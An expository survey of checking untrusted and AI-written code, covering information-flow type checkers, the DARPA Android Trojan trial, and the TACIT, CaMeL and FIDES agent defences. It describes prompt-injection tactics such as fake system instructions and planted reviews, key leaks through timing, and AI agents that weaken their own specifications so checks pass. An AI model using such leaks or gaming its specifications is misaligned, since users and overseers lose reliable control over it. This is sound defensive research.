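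A limit on running time would not prevent this, because the last message would already have revealed the byte by the time the host stopped the program. A certificate that the program always finishes would prevent it if the certificate also ruled out crashes. Askarov and colleagues used crashes to leak data in the same way.

In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov argue that untrusted code calls for a stronger condition, progress-sensitive security, which also covers leaks that occur when a program fails to continue. The weaker condition is more practical for code whose authors can be trusted not to exploit such leaks. According to Askarov and colleagues, enforcing a stronger condition requires either a difficult proof that the program won't hang or severe restrictions, such as a ban on loops that depend on secrets.

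Delays can leak a key much faster:

```
for i = 0 to 255:
    if bit(key, i) = 1:
        wait one second
    send(server, "ok")
```

This program always finishes and sends the same 256 messages whatever the key is, so it satisfies even the stronger condition. But the gaps between messages reveal the key in little more than four minutes. Each extra bit of the key adds at most a second, whereas in a single run of the hanging program each extra bit doubles the work.

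*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that published attacks of both kinds work in practice, and predicts that they will become more attractive as other leaks become easier to prevent. A host could hide the delays by releasing messages only at fixed times, but this would slow every program down. Other such channels include heat, noise and power consumption, which Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, lists in his lecture slides, following a classification that Lampson made in 1973. Ernst and colleagues exclude timing and battery drain from the threats their checker addresses.

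### A certified checker for Java bytecode

Information-flow policies can also work with certificates, as in the checker Barthe and colleagues designed for Java bytecode. Bytecode uses jumps instead of nested branches, which makes it harder to tell which instructions depend on a condition. The producer's tools therefore identify the region of code whose execution depends on each branch and attach these regions as annotations. The consumer's checker confirms that the regions are complete, then checks each instruction against the typing rules. For example, a program may not use a secret index to write to an array with public contents.

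Barthe and colleagues proved in Coq, now called Rocq, that every program these checks accept satisfies noninterference. The definitions and proofs take up about 20,000 lines, partly because noninterference compares two runs. A method call can proceed in five ways, so they had to prove 15 cases to cover every pair.

Because this proof covers the checker itself, a certificate does not need a long proof for each program. Barthe and colleagues propose a certificate that contains the annotations and a very short proof that the checks return "true". The consumer confirms this by running the checks.

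The guarantee from Barthe and colleagues has several gaps. It assumes that a separate checker correctly confirms predictions, such as which exceptions can occur. It does not cover runs that hang, declassification, or programs with several threads. It also assumes that a reference reveals nothing except the contents of the object it points to. Barthe and colleagues note that Hedin and Sands had already found that most implementations of Java's standard library break this assumption, and had written a well-typed Jif program that leaked information by calling library functions. As with Rust and /proc/self/mem, Jif's checker relied on an inaccurate description of the functions a program could call.

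### Tracking data while the program runs

Many security tools track data as a program runs instead of checking the program beforehand. This technique, called taint tracking, labels sensitive or untrusted data and copies the label wherever the data goes. It needs no annotations from the producer and works on programs that consumers receive only as machine code.

But a tracker follows only one run and can't compare it with what would have happened if the secret had been different. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) concluded that taint tracking is quite robust for protecting trusted software from attack but will be of limited use against malware designed to evade it. A type checker examines both sides of every branch before the program runs, so an author can't hide an implicit flow on the side a particular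 run doesn't take.

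## Tests of information-flow checking on hostile and AI-written programs

The fullest test of an information-flow type checker against hostile authors took place more than a decade ago. DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired five companies to write Android apps that would get past the checker Ernst and colleagues had built at the University of Washington. The 20 people who worked on the apps had the checker's source code, its documentation and the researchers' own analysis of its weaknesses. They delivered 72 apps in five batches over eight months, and saw the results for the first three batches, so they could adapt. Fifty-seven of the apps were Trojans, which hide harmful behaviour behind a useful function.

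### What the checker caught

In 47 of the Trojans, the harm involved a flow of information that did not fit the app's description. The checker caught 45 of these, or 96 per cent. Nineteen of the 47 involved only Android's ordinary permissions. One was a game that had innocent reasons for both its permissions, to load photos from the phone's storage and to send high scores to a server, but it also uploaded the photos.

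The other 28 required finer labels than Android's. Seventeen involved sources or destinations that the researchers had added, such as random numbers and the system log. Eleven required labels that named a particular address, file or phone number. For example, one app sent the user's location to maps.google-cc.com as well as to maps.google.com.

The checker gave constants in the code their own label, LITERAL, and treated them as untrusted because the vendor might have chosen them to do harm. A word game that sent text messages to a fixed number therefore showed a flow from LITERAL to SEND_SMS. This partly addresses the problem of harm written into a program's constants, but someone still has to notice that a word game has no reason to send text messages.

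The type system of Volpano and colleagues restricts everything inside a branch that depends on a secret. Ernst and colleagues thought this caused too many false alarms, so their checker instead flags the branch and a person decides whether it leaks anything. These flags exposed two apps that waited for a text message with certain characters before doing harm. The companies had also used the time, the phone's location and random numbers as triggers, but stopped because the checker's warnings made these triggers easy to find. None of the apps used a branch to leak data, so the test doesn't show how reliably a person would catch such a leak.

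The published detection rate for all the Trojans is 82 per cent (47 of 57), but the list of apps marks only 45 as caught, which is 79 per cent. The higher figure seems to include two apps that the checker missed but the researchers expected a planned extension to catch. The University of Washington's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017), the final report to the sponsor, repeats the 82 per cent figure.

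### What it missed

The 12 missed Trojans did five kinds of harm, which call for different policies:

| Harm | Apps | Policy that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Draining the battery | 4 | A limit on energy use |
| Slowing the phone down | 3 | A limit on processor time or memory |
| Corrupting the user's data | 2 | A specification of the correct result |
| Emailing or storing private text unencrypted | 2 | A rule that data must pass through encryption first |
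| Clickjacking, which tricks the user into tapping something | 1 | A rule about what the app may display and where taps may go |

So seven of the 12 were attacks on resources, although a resource limit high enough for a demanding app might have let some of them through. One of the two that corrupted data was a backup app that swapped digits in a phone number, much as the sync program could change digits in Ana's notes.

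The researchers planned to catch the two encryption cases by letting a policy specify the route data takes as well as its endpoints. For example, a policy could allow location data to go to the internet only after passing through an encryption module.

DARPA also hired a control team of four PhD students to look for malware with other tools in two of the batches, which contained 18 apps, 13 of them malicious. The researchers, using their checker and some simple search tools, were faster and more accurate than the control team, but still misjudged at least a fifth of the apps. In one batch, the researchers spent 42 minutes per app and classified 80 per cent correctly, while the control team spent 9.5 hours and got 60 per cent right. In the other, the researchers spent 1.25 hours per app and got 75 per cent right, while the control team spent 2.3 hours and got 63 per cent right.

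### Who does the work, and how long it takes

Ernst and colleagues designed the checker for an app store in which the vendor declares the permitted flows, annotates the source code and justifies every declassification. The vendor does this tedious work because it already understands the code. The checker confirms that the annotations match both the code and the declared flows, so nobody has to trust the vendor's annotations. An auditor then compares the flows with the app's description, judges each justification and reviews the flagged branches.

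The Trojans came with only a few sentences of description and no flow lists or annotations, so the test left out part of this process. In a real store, a hostile vendor could declare a harmful flow and give a plausible reason for it. One company tried something similar by saying it needed internet access for automatic updates.

The researchers measured the effort separately, on 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines of code. Five researchers added 580 annotations, or about 6 per 100 lines. This took about 16 minutes per 100 lines, most of it spent working out what unfamiliar code did. Two graduate students then audited the apps in 269 minutes, or about 3 minutes per 100 lines. They spent about a third of that time on the flow lists and the rest on declassifications and 213 flagged branches. They rejected the one malicious app after five minutes and accepted the other ten. Many of the flows that surprised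 them turned out to be necessary, so an auditor can't reject a flow just because it looks odd.

At the same rate, an audit of 500,000 lines, slightly less than the Zig version of Bun, would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The auditor would review about 1,400 declassifications and 11,000 branches. Annotating the code by hand would take a further 1,300 hours. These are rough estimates, because the largest app in the trial had only 1,547 lines. Keeping up with Claude's peak output of 1,300 lines a minute during the Bun port would take 39 auditors.

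The Trojans were also written for the test and may not resemble real malware. The researchers extended the checker between batches, which may have tuned it to those five companies' Trojans. The checker does not analyse native machine code, and it forbids apps that load new code while running. The consumer also has to trust the checker's hand-written annotations for 10,470 methods in Android's library.

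### Typed capabilities for code that AI agents write

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that read files or send email. If it writes a new program for each step, nobody has time to spend half an hour auditing every thousand lines. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes these programs in Scala 3 and a compiler checks them before they run. TACIT treats the agent's model as a possible attacker. It also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or file that the agent reads.

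In TACIT, a program can affect the outside world only through *capabilities*, which are values that grant access to something, such as a file or a network connection. Scala's types record which capabilities a function can use:

```
String ->{f} Unit    may use the file f
String -> Int        may use no capability
```

A function of the second kind is called pure. It can compute a result but cannot write a file or send a message.

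TACIT returns the contents of secret files inside a wrapper called Classified. A program can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result stays in the wrapper. If the user's key is in a secret folder, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

```
key.map(k => length(k))          accepted
key.map(k => send(server, k))    rejected
```

The second function uses the network, so its type is wrong. The agent can print the length, but its model receives only asterisks. The user sees the real value through a separate channel. For tasks such as summarising a secret document, the program can pass the contents to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary also stays in the wrapper.

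This makes approval much simpler than in the app store. The user only once marks certain folders as secret, and the agent lacks the capability needed to unwrap their contents. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same feature of Scala to programs with gaps that a model fills in. Code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project whose secret folder held access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, some of which impersonated system instructions, claimed that the secrets were only test data, or supplied ready-made Scala code to read them. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator. Each of two models therefore faced 131 trials with the wrapper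 and 131 without it.

With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most leaks came from users asking for the secrets, not from prompt injections. Even without the wrapper, the models refused or ignored most attacks, so the compiler had relatively few leaks to stop. The type system is a better reason to trust the wrapper than these results, because it applies to every program the model could write.

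The wrapper did not appear to make the models worse at ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of them with the wrapper and 83.3 per cent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gain is partly an artefact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

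They also tested whether models do worse when they write typed Scala instead of calling tools in the usual way. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent with Scala and 43.3 per cent without it, a difference of five problems.

TACIT has gaps that a hostile model could use. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from its guarantees, so an agent could leak Ana's 256-bit key through the timing of 256 calls to a pure function, one bit per call. If a program starts another program, the types do not constrain the second program, and the only protection is the list of permitted commands. The basic type system has a machine-checked soundness proof, but the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses does not yet have its own proof.

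The wrapper also protects only what the user has marked. If Ana marks the folder with her key but not the one with her notes, a program can still send the notes to the wrong account.

### Tracking flows in a model's plan

CaMeL and FIDES (both 2025) track data while an AI agent runs. They are designed for an honest model that reads hostile data, so they treat the agent as a vulnerable program rather than a harmful one.

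Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, one model turns the user's request into a plan in restricted Python. The other extracts values from untrusted data but can't call tools or instruct the first model. Suppose Ana asks the agent to email meeting notes to the address given in them. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it could replace the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these labels before each tool call. The policy could block the email if the new address isn't among the notes' permitted readers.

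CaMeL does not certify a plan before running it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that strong information-flow guarantees are difficult in Python because of its dynamic types, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and alter itself).

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels the model's whole conversation as well as individual values. The conversation has the integrity label T (trusted) only if every message in it is T. A single email from a stranger makes it U (untrusted), and a policy can then stop the agent from taking any consequential action, such as sending email.

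If nothing else changed, the agent would become nearly useless after reading its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, so the conversation stays trusted. This works for forwarding a report, but not for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. For some of these requests, a separate model can read the variable and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker may still influence the answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

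Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but every design they tested allowed practical attacks without policy checks. With its policies on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when using o1, a reasoning model. With policy checks off, it did 6.3 per cent worse than the basic planner, which indicates how much the extra machinery alone reduces useful work. Both models are old, so the figures may differ for current ones.

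Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published results. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each system completed:

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
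| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

TACIT completed far fewer of the workspace and Slack tasks than CaMeL when both used o4-mini-high, and CaMeL failed nearly all the travel tasks with Gemini. Odersky and colleagues still call the two systems' scores comparable. The comparison has no unprotected baseline, so it doesn't show how much either system reduced task completion.

Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In the one that got past TACIT, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the recommendation to the user, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. These results are good, but the attacks came with the benchmark. Nobody had studied TACIT's source code for months to find a way past it, as DARPA's five companies did with the Android checker.

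### Does AI make checking cheaper?

AI can greatly reduce the producer's share of the work. In the Android trial, people spent most of their annotation time working out what the code did, whereas a model can annotate code as it writes it. The Scala results suggest that models can learn such types easily. In the customer-service tests, the share of programs that needed a retry because of compiler errors ranged from 0.3 to 7.9 per cent. Those programs were short, however, and annotating half a million lines would be a much harder test.

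The auditor's share is harder to reduce, because approving a flow is a judgement that no checker can confirm. A model could summarise the flows and point out unusual ones, but if the consumer let it approve flows, the model would become part of the trusted computing base.

Some of the audit could still be avoided. The students spent about two-thirds of their time on declassifications and flagged branches, whose number depends partly on how a program is written. A consumer could reject programs with avoidable ones and have the model rewrite its code until it complied. Someone would still have to review the flow list, but it is short, and the students took about nine minutes per app to review it. Its length depends more on what a program is for than on how much code it contains, so the 250-hour estimate for 500,000 lines could fall considerably.

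A short list helps only if someone reads it carefully. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that developers who let AI write their code tend to accept whatever it proposes, so any step that needs their judgement becomes the weak point. He would build security rules into the way models generate code, such as requiring a bounds check on every array access. That suits rules that are the same for every program, but someone still has to decide which servers may receive Ana's notes.

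A hostile producer could exploit that decision openly. Suppose the sync program's flow list includes "notes → diagnostics server" and explains that this helps the developers investigate failed backups. The annotations are accurate and the checker accepts the program. If the auditor believes the explanation, whoever runs that server receives Ana's notes.

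## Policies on what a program does over time

A list of permitted flows controls where data may go, but not the order in which a program acts. For example, it can't require a backup program to upload a file before deleting it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the *security automaton*, a standard way to write rules about order. It is a state machine that reads a program's actions one by one and rejects the first forbidden one.

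### Two automata for the sync program

A security automaton has a set of states, some of them initial, and a function δ that gives the possible next states for each state and action. It keeps track of the set Q of states it could currently be in. When the program takes action a, the new set is

Q′ = all states in δ(q, a) for any q in Q

If Q′ is empty, the automaton rejects the action. For the rule "no sending after reading the key file", two states are enough:

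```
key unread:   read the key file → key read
              anything else     → key unread
key read:     send              → no next state
              anything else     → key read
```

An automaton may have infinitely many states, so it can also remember things like a list of files. Suppose the host offers a function that uploads a whole file, and Ana wants no note deleted until it has a backup. An automaton for this rule keeps a list of files, which starts empty:

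```
upload f:   add f to the list
write f:    remove f from the list
delete f:   allowed only if f is on the list
```

The table shows how the two automata treat harmful versions of the sync program.

| Harmful version | No sending after reading the key | No deletion before upload |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads the private key | Stopped | Passes |
| Copies the key into a note and uploads the note the next day | Passes | Passes |
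| Uploads the notes to its author's account | Passes | Passes |
| Deletes notes it never uploaded | Passes | Stopped |
| Changes digits in the notes, then uploads them | Passes | Passes |

The version that waits a day succeeds because each run starts again in the state "key unread". Ana could prevent this by forbidding the program to write files, as well as send, once it has read the key.

The automaton rejects any message sent after a program reads the key, whatever the message contains. It therefore stops the programs that leaked the key by hanging or by pausing between messages, because they have to send messages after reading it. The typing rules for information flow accepted those programs. But the automaton also rejects a harmless program that uploads an encrypted copy of the key. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule of this kind.

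The rule also depends on its definition of "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition must include them all. For instance, a program could put part of the key in the name of a made-up website, then ask the network for that website's address.

### What a monitor can enforce

A host can run a security automaton beside the program and stop the program when the automaton rejects an action. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce, given that it sees only the actions so far and can only let the program continue or stop it. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

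- It judges each run separately, because the monitor never sees the other runs.
- If it forbids the beginning of a run, it forbids every continuation. The program might end at that point, so the monitor can't wait to see whether later actions put things right.
- If it forbids a run, it does so after a finite number of actions, because the monitor has to act at some point.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*, roughly a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Both automata for the sync program express safety properties. Noninterference fails the first condition because it compares runs. A rule that the program must eventually back up Ana's notes fails the second because it forbids a run that ends before the backup but allows the same run if it continues and backs up the notes.

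A program can't break a safety property by doing less. If the honest sync program satisfies one, so does a version that silently stops uploading for good in June, and Ana may not find out until she needs a backup from July.

A monitor that can only stop a program also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a shared printer, because time passes even after the program stops. It could enforce the limit if the policy counted the program's steps instead of seconds. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that can insert or hold back actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

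The result does not limit certificates in the same way. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from it because they can analyse all of a program's possible runs. A proof can therefore show that every run of the sync program uploads the notes, provided it may assume that the network and server work.

### Turning an automaton into a certificate

Appel and Felten show how to include a security automaton in the definition of safety used for memory. They give the machine an imaginary register s that holds the automaton's current state. If G is the set of permitted transitions, a call to host function f has a next state only if

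(s, f, s′) ∈ G

where s′ is the register's new value. A program that makes a forbidden call gets stuck, just like one that reads a forbidden address, so it has no safety proof.

The host no longer has to run the automaton. The producer can keep a copy of the state in an ordinary variable and test it where necessary:

```
if not key_read:
    send(server, data)
```

The proof must then show that the variable always matches the automaton's state. If a program opens only the notes file, the state is always "key unread", so the compiler can leave out both the variable and the test.

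Finding such a proof by hand would be laborious, but Appel and Felten point to a type system by David Walker that lets a compiler produce it automatically, much as typed assembly language does for memory safety. The types record what is known about the automaton's state at each point in the program. In the example, the checker would normally reject a call to `send` after the program reads a file the user chose, because that file might be the key. Inside the `if`, the types show that the program has not read the key, so the checker accepts the call. A program that left out a necessary test would have the wrong type.

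Imaginary registers can express other policies too. To make a program let others run, Appel and Felten use one to hold a budget of K instructions, which every call to the host renews. A compiler can satisfy this policy by adding a real counter to each stretch of code and calling `yield` when the count runs out. Another imaginary register can hold the number of locks a program has, so that a policy can limit it.

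The rules about logging all output and forwarding only received packets use registers that record the program's whole history. Appel and Felten say that security automata can't express these rules, but their automata track only which function a program calls. Schneider's automata can also track the arguments and store any number of packets, so one could enforce the forwarding rule. One could also enforce the logging rule if the program had to write each log entry before the output.

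Appel and Felten's logic is so general that no algorithm can find a proof for every program that complies with its policy. In 2001 they therefore recommended policies for which a compiler can generate compliant code and its proof, since software engineers can't be expected to write proofs by hand. AI systems have since helped write more than 60,000 lines of proof for Keel, the checker for eBPF certificates, so a consumer may now be able to require policies that a compiler can't prove on its own.

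### Programs that come with a model of their behaviour

A certificate proves that a program satisfies one particular policy, so the producer has to know which policy each consumer wants. In *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003), the producer sends a model of the program's behaviour instead of a proof, and the consumer checks the model against a policy that can stay private.

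The model is a state machine whose transitions are system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It includes details such as file names and which open file each write goes to. If B(X) is the set of all behaviours that X allows, the consumer needs to know two things about the program A, its model M and the policy P:

B(A) ⊆ B(M) and B(M) ⊆ B(P)

If a program does only what its model allows, and the model satisfies the policy, then the program satisfies the policy too. The consumer's software can check the model against the policy before the program runs, because a model is much simpler than a program. It combines the model with an automaton that recognises violations, then looks for a path on which one occurs. It is hard to prove that machine code follows its model, so Sekar and colleagues use a monitor that stops the program if it departs from the model.

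The producer makes the model by running the program on test cases and recording its system calls. The software creates one state for each place in the program that makes a call, which preserves the program's loops and branches. It also looks for recurring values, such as a file number that one call returns and a later call uses. If the program legitimately does something the tests missed, the monitor will stop it. The consumer then loses the work in progress, but the policy still holds.

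Sekar and colleagues tried this on three ordinary Linux programs:

| Program | States in model | Time to check model | Slowdown from monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| xpdf, a document viewer | 125 | 1.0 ms | 30% |
| Gaim, an instant messenger | 283 | 1.8 ms | 21% |
| http-analyze, which summarises web server logs | 158 | 0.7 ms | 2.4% |

Most of the slowdown came from working out which part of the program had made each system call, and Sekar and colleagues thought they could at least halve it. Making a model was slower, but the producer does this only once. Recording the calls slowed a program by 40 to 200 per cent, and learning from about 100,000 of them took a few minutes.

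The document viewer's model satisfied a policy that restricted the program's network connections and barred it from creating files outside a temporary folder, changing existing files or starting other programs. The other two models violated their policies because http-analyze writes its report as a web page with two folders of supporting files, and Gaim uses its settings files. In both cases, Sekar and colleagues relaxed the policy and ran the program.

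The model made these decisions easier by reducing them to a short list that http-analyze's user could review before starting the program. A simple monitor would have interrupted the user close to 100 times, once for each file. In Sekar and colleagues' experience, people give up after about three such prompts and either discard the program or click "yes to all".

All three programs were harmless, so the trials show that the method is practical but not how well it resists attack. A hostile producer gains little by sending a false model, because the monitor enforces whatever model it receives. Sending an accurate model with a plausible excuse would work better. Two of the three trials ended with a more permissive policy, and a hostile producer could hope for the same response. The sync program that uploads to its author's account might not even need an excuse, because its model lists only reading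 the notes and contacting the backup server.

### A definition of clean software

Volkswagen's engine software kept emissions within the limit during official tests but not on the road. Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018), in *Facets of Software Doping*, treat this as *software doping*, in which a manufacturer hides a function that serves somebody's interests against those of the user or society. Other examples are printers that reject another company's compatible cartridges and phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark.

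Their formal definitions compare what a program does in similar situations. They leave out the manufacturer's intention because it is hard to establish. For example, an update that disabled iPhones repaired by independent shops looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake.

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, start with a simple version. Let S(p)(i) be the output of program S with parameter p and input i. For a printer, p is the cartridge and i is the document. The program is *clean* if

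S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

for all compatible cartridges p and p′ and every standard document i. A printer that rejects other brands fails. Limiting the rule to standard documents leaves the manufacturer free to add a new file format that only its own cartridges support.

This version doesn't catch Volkswagen. If the standard inputs are the official tests, a car that behaves well in those tests is clean, however much it pollutes elsewhere. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore define a *robustly clean* program, which must also behave well near the standard inputs. Leaving out the parameter, and assuming that the program always gives the same output for the same input, the condition is that for every standard input i and any input i′,

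if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κₒ

Here d_in measures the distance between two inputs, and d_out measures the distance between two outputs. These two distances, the tolerances κᵢ and κₒ, and the list of standard inputs are part of a contract between manufacturer and user.

Suppose the input is a car's speed throughout a drive and the output is its nitrogen oxide emissions. Let d_in be the largest difference in speed between two drives at any moment, with κᵢ = 5 km/h and κₒ = 40 mg/km. All figures are invented. Two cars each emit 70 mg/km in the official test. On a drive that is 4 km/h faster throughout, one emits 90 mg/km and the other, whose software detects that this isn't a test, emits 900 mg/km. The differences are 20 and 830 mg/km, and only the first is within κₒ, so only the first car can be robustly clean.

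The manufacturer of the second car can read the contract too. If it changes the software to allow for differences of up to 6 km/h, the car will behave well on every drive the contract covers, and will be robustly clean while emitting 900 mg/km on others. D'Argenio and colleagues' most general definition removes the sharp cut-off by replacing κₒ with a function of the distance:

d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

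With f(d) = 10d, a drive that differs from the test by 7 km/h may change emissions by at most 70 mg/km, so the car fails again. The function can be infinite beyond some distance, where there may be good reason for the engine to behave differently.

That distance is hard to set. Suppose f is infinite above 20 km/h. An ordinary drive will soon differ from the test by more than that, for instance when the car is waiting at a red light and the test schedule has it going 50 km/h. The contract would then cover only drives that closely imitate the test, and the software could pollute on almost all others. A better d_in might compare average speeds and accelerations instead of speeds at each moment.

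The choice of d_in also determines which triggers the definition covers. For example, d_in can assign a distance of zero to two inputs that differ only in whether the air conditioning is on. A car that pollutes much more with it on, as General Motors' Cadillacs did, would then fail. But κₒ must be large enough to allow the extra emissions that powering the air conditioning causes in a car that isn't cheating. A legal limit is also needed, since a car that emits 900 mg/km everywhere satisfies the definition.

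Because these definitions compare two runs, a producer can prove that a program satisfies them using the same methods as for noninterference. D'Argenio and colleagues did so for small example programs in which a formula represented the engine's chemistry. For a real car, Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues propose measuring the exhaust. Two drives that break the inequality show that a car is not clean, but no number of drives can show that it is clean. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) reports that robust cleanness has proved suitable for detecting emissions cheating. It attributes the scandal to reliance on a single, precisely defined test, which software could easily recognise. The European Union had only one test cycle at the time.

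### Harmful programs with permitted actions

Schneider defines a policy as a condition on the set of a program's possible runs, which is broad enough to include noninterference and the definitions of clean software as well as automata. Each run is a sequence of whatever actions or states the policy records. If Runs(A) is the set for program A, then for any policy P,

if Runs(A) = Runs(B), then A satisfies P exactly when B does

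If a harmful program has the same recorded runs as a permitted one, every policy stated over those records must permit it too. For a safety property, the harmful program's runs only need to be among the permitted program's possible runs.

If a policy records only file names and servers, the sync program that uploads Ana's notes to the program author's account produces the same record as the honest version. The policy can distinguish them if it also records the account. It would still allow the version that changes digits in the notes, unless it recorded the contents of each file and required the uploaded copy to match the original. Similarly, the policy can distinguish the encrypting backup from the ransomware version only if it records whose key each one uses.

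## Full specifications for AI-written software and the problem of defining harm

Most of the policies so far list what a program must not do. A consumer can instead demand a complete specification, which defines everything the program must do and so excludes everything else. AI systems have begun to write programs along with proofs that the programs meet such specifications.

### A complete specification for the sync program

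Ana wants the server's copy to equal her local notes, and she wants the program to send and change nothing else. To make this exact, let U be the list of messages that an honest backup has to send. In alphabetical order of file name, it contains an upload to Ana's account for each note on her machine, and a removal for each file in the account that she no longer keeps. Let local be the contents of every file on her machine before a run, and local′ the contents afterwards. Let notes be the part of local in her notes folder, server′ the contents of her account after the run, and sent the list of messages the program sends. Whatever the starting state, the program must finish, with

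```
local′  = local
sent    = U, cut off after the first message that fails
server′ = notes, if no message fails
```

The table shows which lines the harmful versions break.

| Harmful version | Line it breaks |
|---|---|
| Uploads the private key | sent |
| Copies the key into a note and uploads the note the next day | local′ |
| Uploads the notes to its author's account | sent |
| Deletes the notes, or encrypts them with a criminal's key | local′ |
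| Changes digits in the notes as it uploads them | sent, server′ |
| Stops backing up in June | sent, server′ |

The specification also prevents the program from leaking the key through its choice of messages. U depends only on the notes and the account, so a different key can't change what the program sends.

Small changes to the specification's wording would undo this. If it let the program send the messages in any order, a harmful program could encode Ana's whole 256-bit key in the order of a single day's uploads, because there are more than 2²⁵⁶ ways to order 58 notes. If the specification applied only when the network worked, the program could upload the key after any failed connection.

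That last gap is an example of a general one. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the standard definition of a correct program, in which φ is a condition on the starting state s and ψ relates s to the final state t:

for all s and t: if φ(s) holds and the program takes s to t, then ψ(s, t) holds

When the precondition φ is false, the specification allows the program to do anything, so if φ is never true, every program satisfies the specification. The paper warns that an AI agent that writes its own specification can restrict the inputs to an easy case and leave out the behaviour its user asked for. A hostile producer could write a program that does harm only on the inputs that φ excludes.

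Ana's specification still allows the program to read the key, as long as it doesn't send it, and to waste processor time. The program can also leak the key by varying the pauses between uploads, because none of the specification's three lines covers timing.

A more serious problem is that the specification can require the program to do harm. Suppose ransomware encrypts Ana's notes on Monday. On Tuesday the sync program must replace the good copies on the server with the encrypted ones, because server′ has to equal notes. A program that kept the good copies would have no valid certificate. Ana wanted protection against losing her notes but specified a mirror of them. She could require the server to keep old versions for a month, but she would have to think of this before she lost any notes.

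### How well AI systems write verified programs

Until recently, few producers could have supplied a proof that their software met a complete specification. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-QED* that the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly twenty person-years. AI systems have greatly reduced the labor such proofs require.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. One task was to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and the specification required the result's value to equal their sum. Between them, the models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a version of Rust for verified programs) and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18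 per cent. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to construct more of it.

Those results are now out of date. According to *SeVerus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks in a later test of Verus proofs, at an average cost of $13.65 each. *SeVerus* also tested three models and found that all three solved fewer tasks, at a higher cost, as it removed more of the original proof from the programs.

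Results in Lean have changed in a similar way. Each of the 161 small problems in the CLEVER benchmark starts with a description in English. The model has to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote, then write a program and prove that it meets the person's specification. In the original tests, published in 2025, no system completed all of these steps on more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised this to 59 problems using Claude Opus 4.6, which also had better tools and more time than the earlier systems.

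Errors in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Four problems were impossible because of other defects, including one that depended on the unsolved Collatz conjecture. For 151 of the other 157 problems, or 96 per cent, Claude wrote its own defensible specification and a program that provably met it. That figure relies on Claude's own judgement of which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning.

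Larger programs are harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 pieces of real software into Lean projects, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. With 90 minutes for each project, GPT-5.5 completed 27 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Ten projects were not completed by any model. Newer models may do better.

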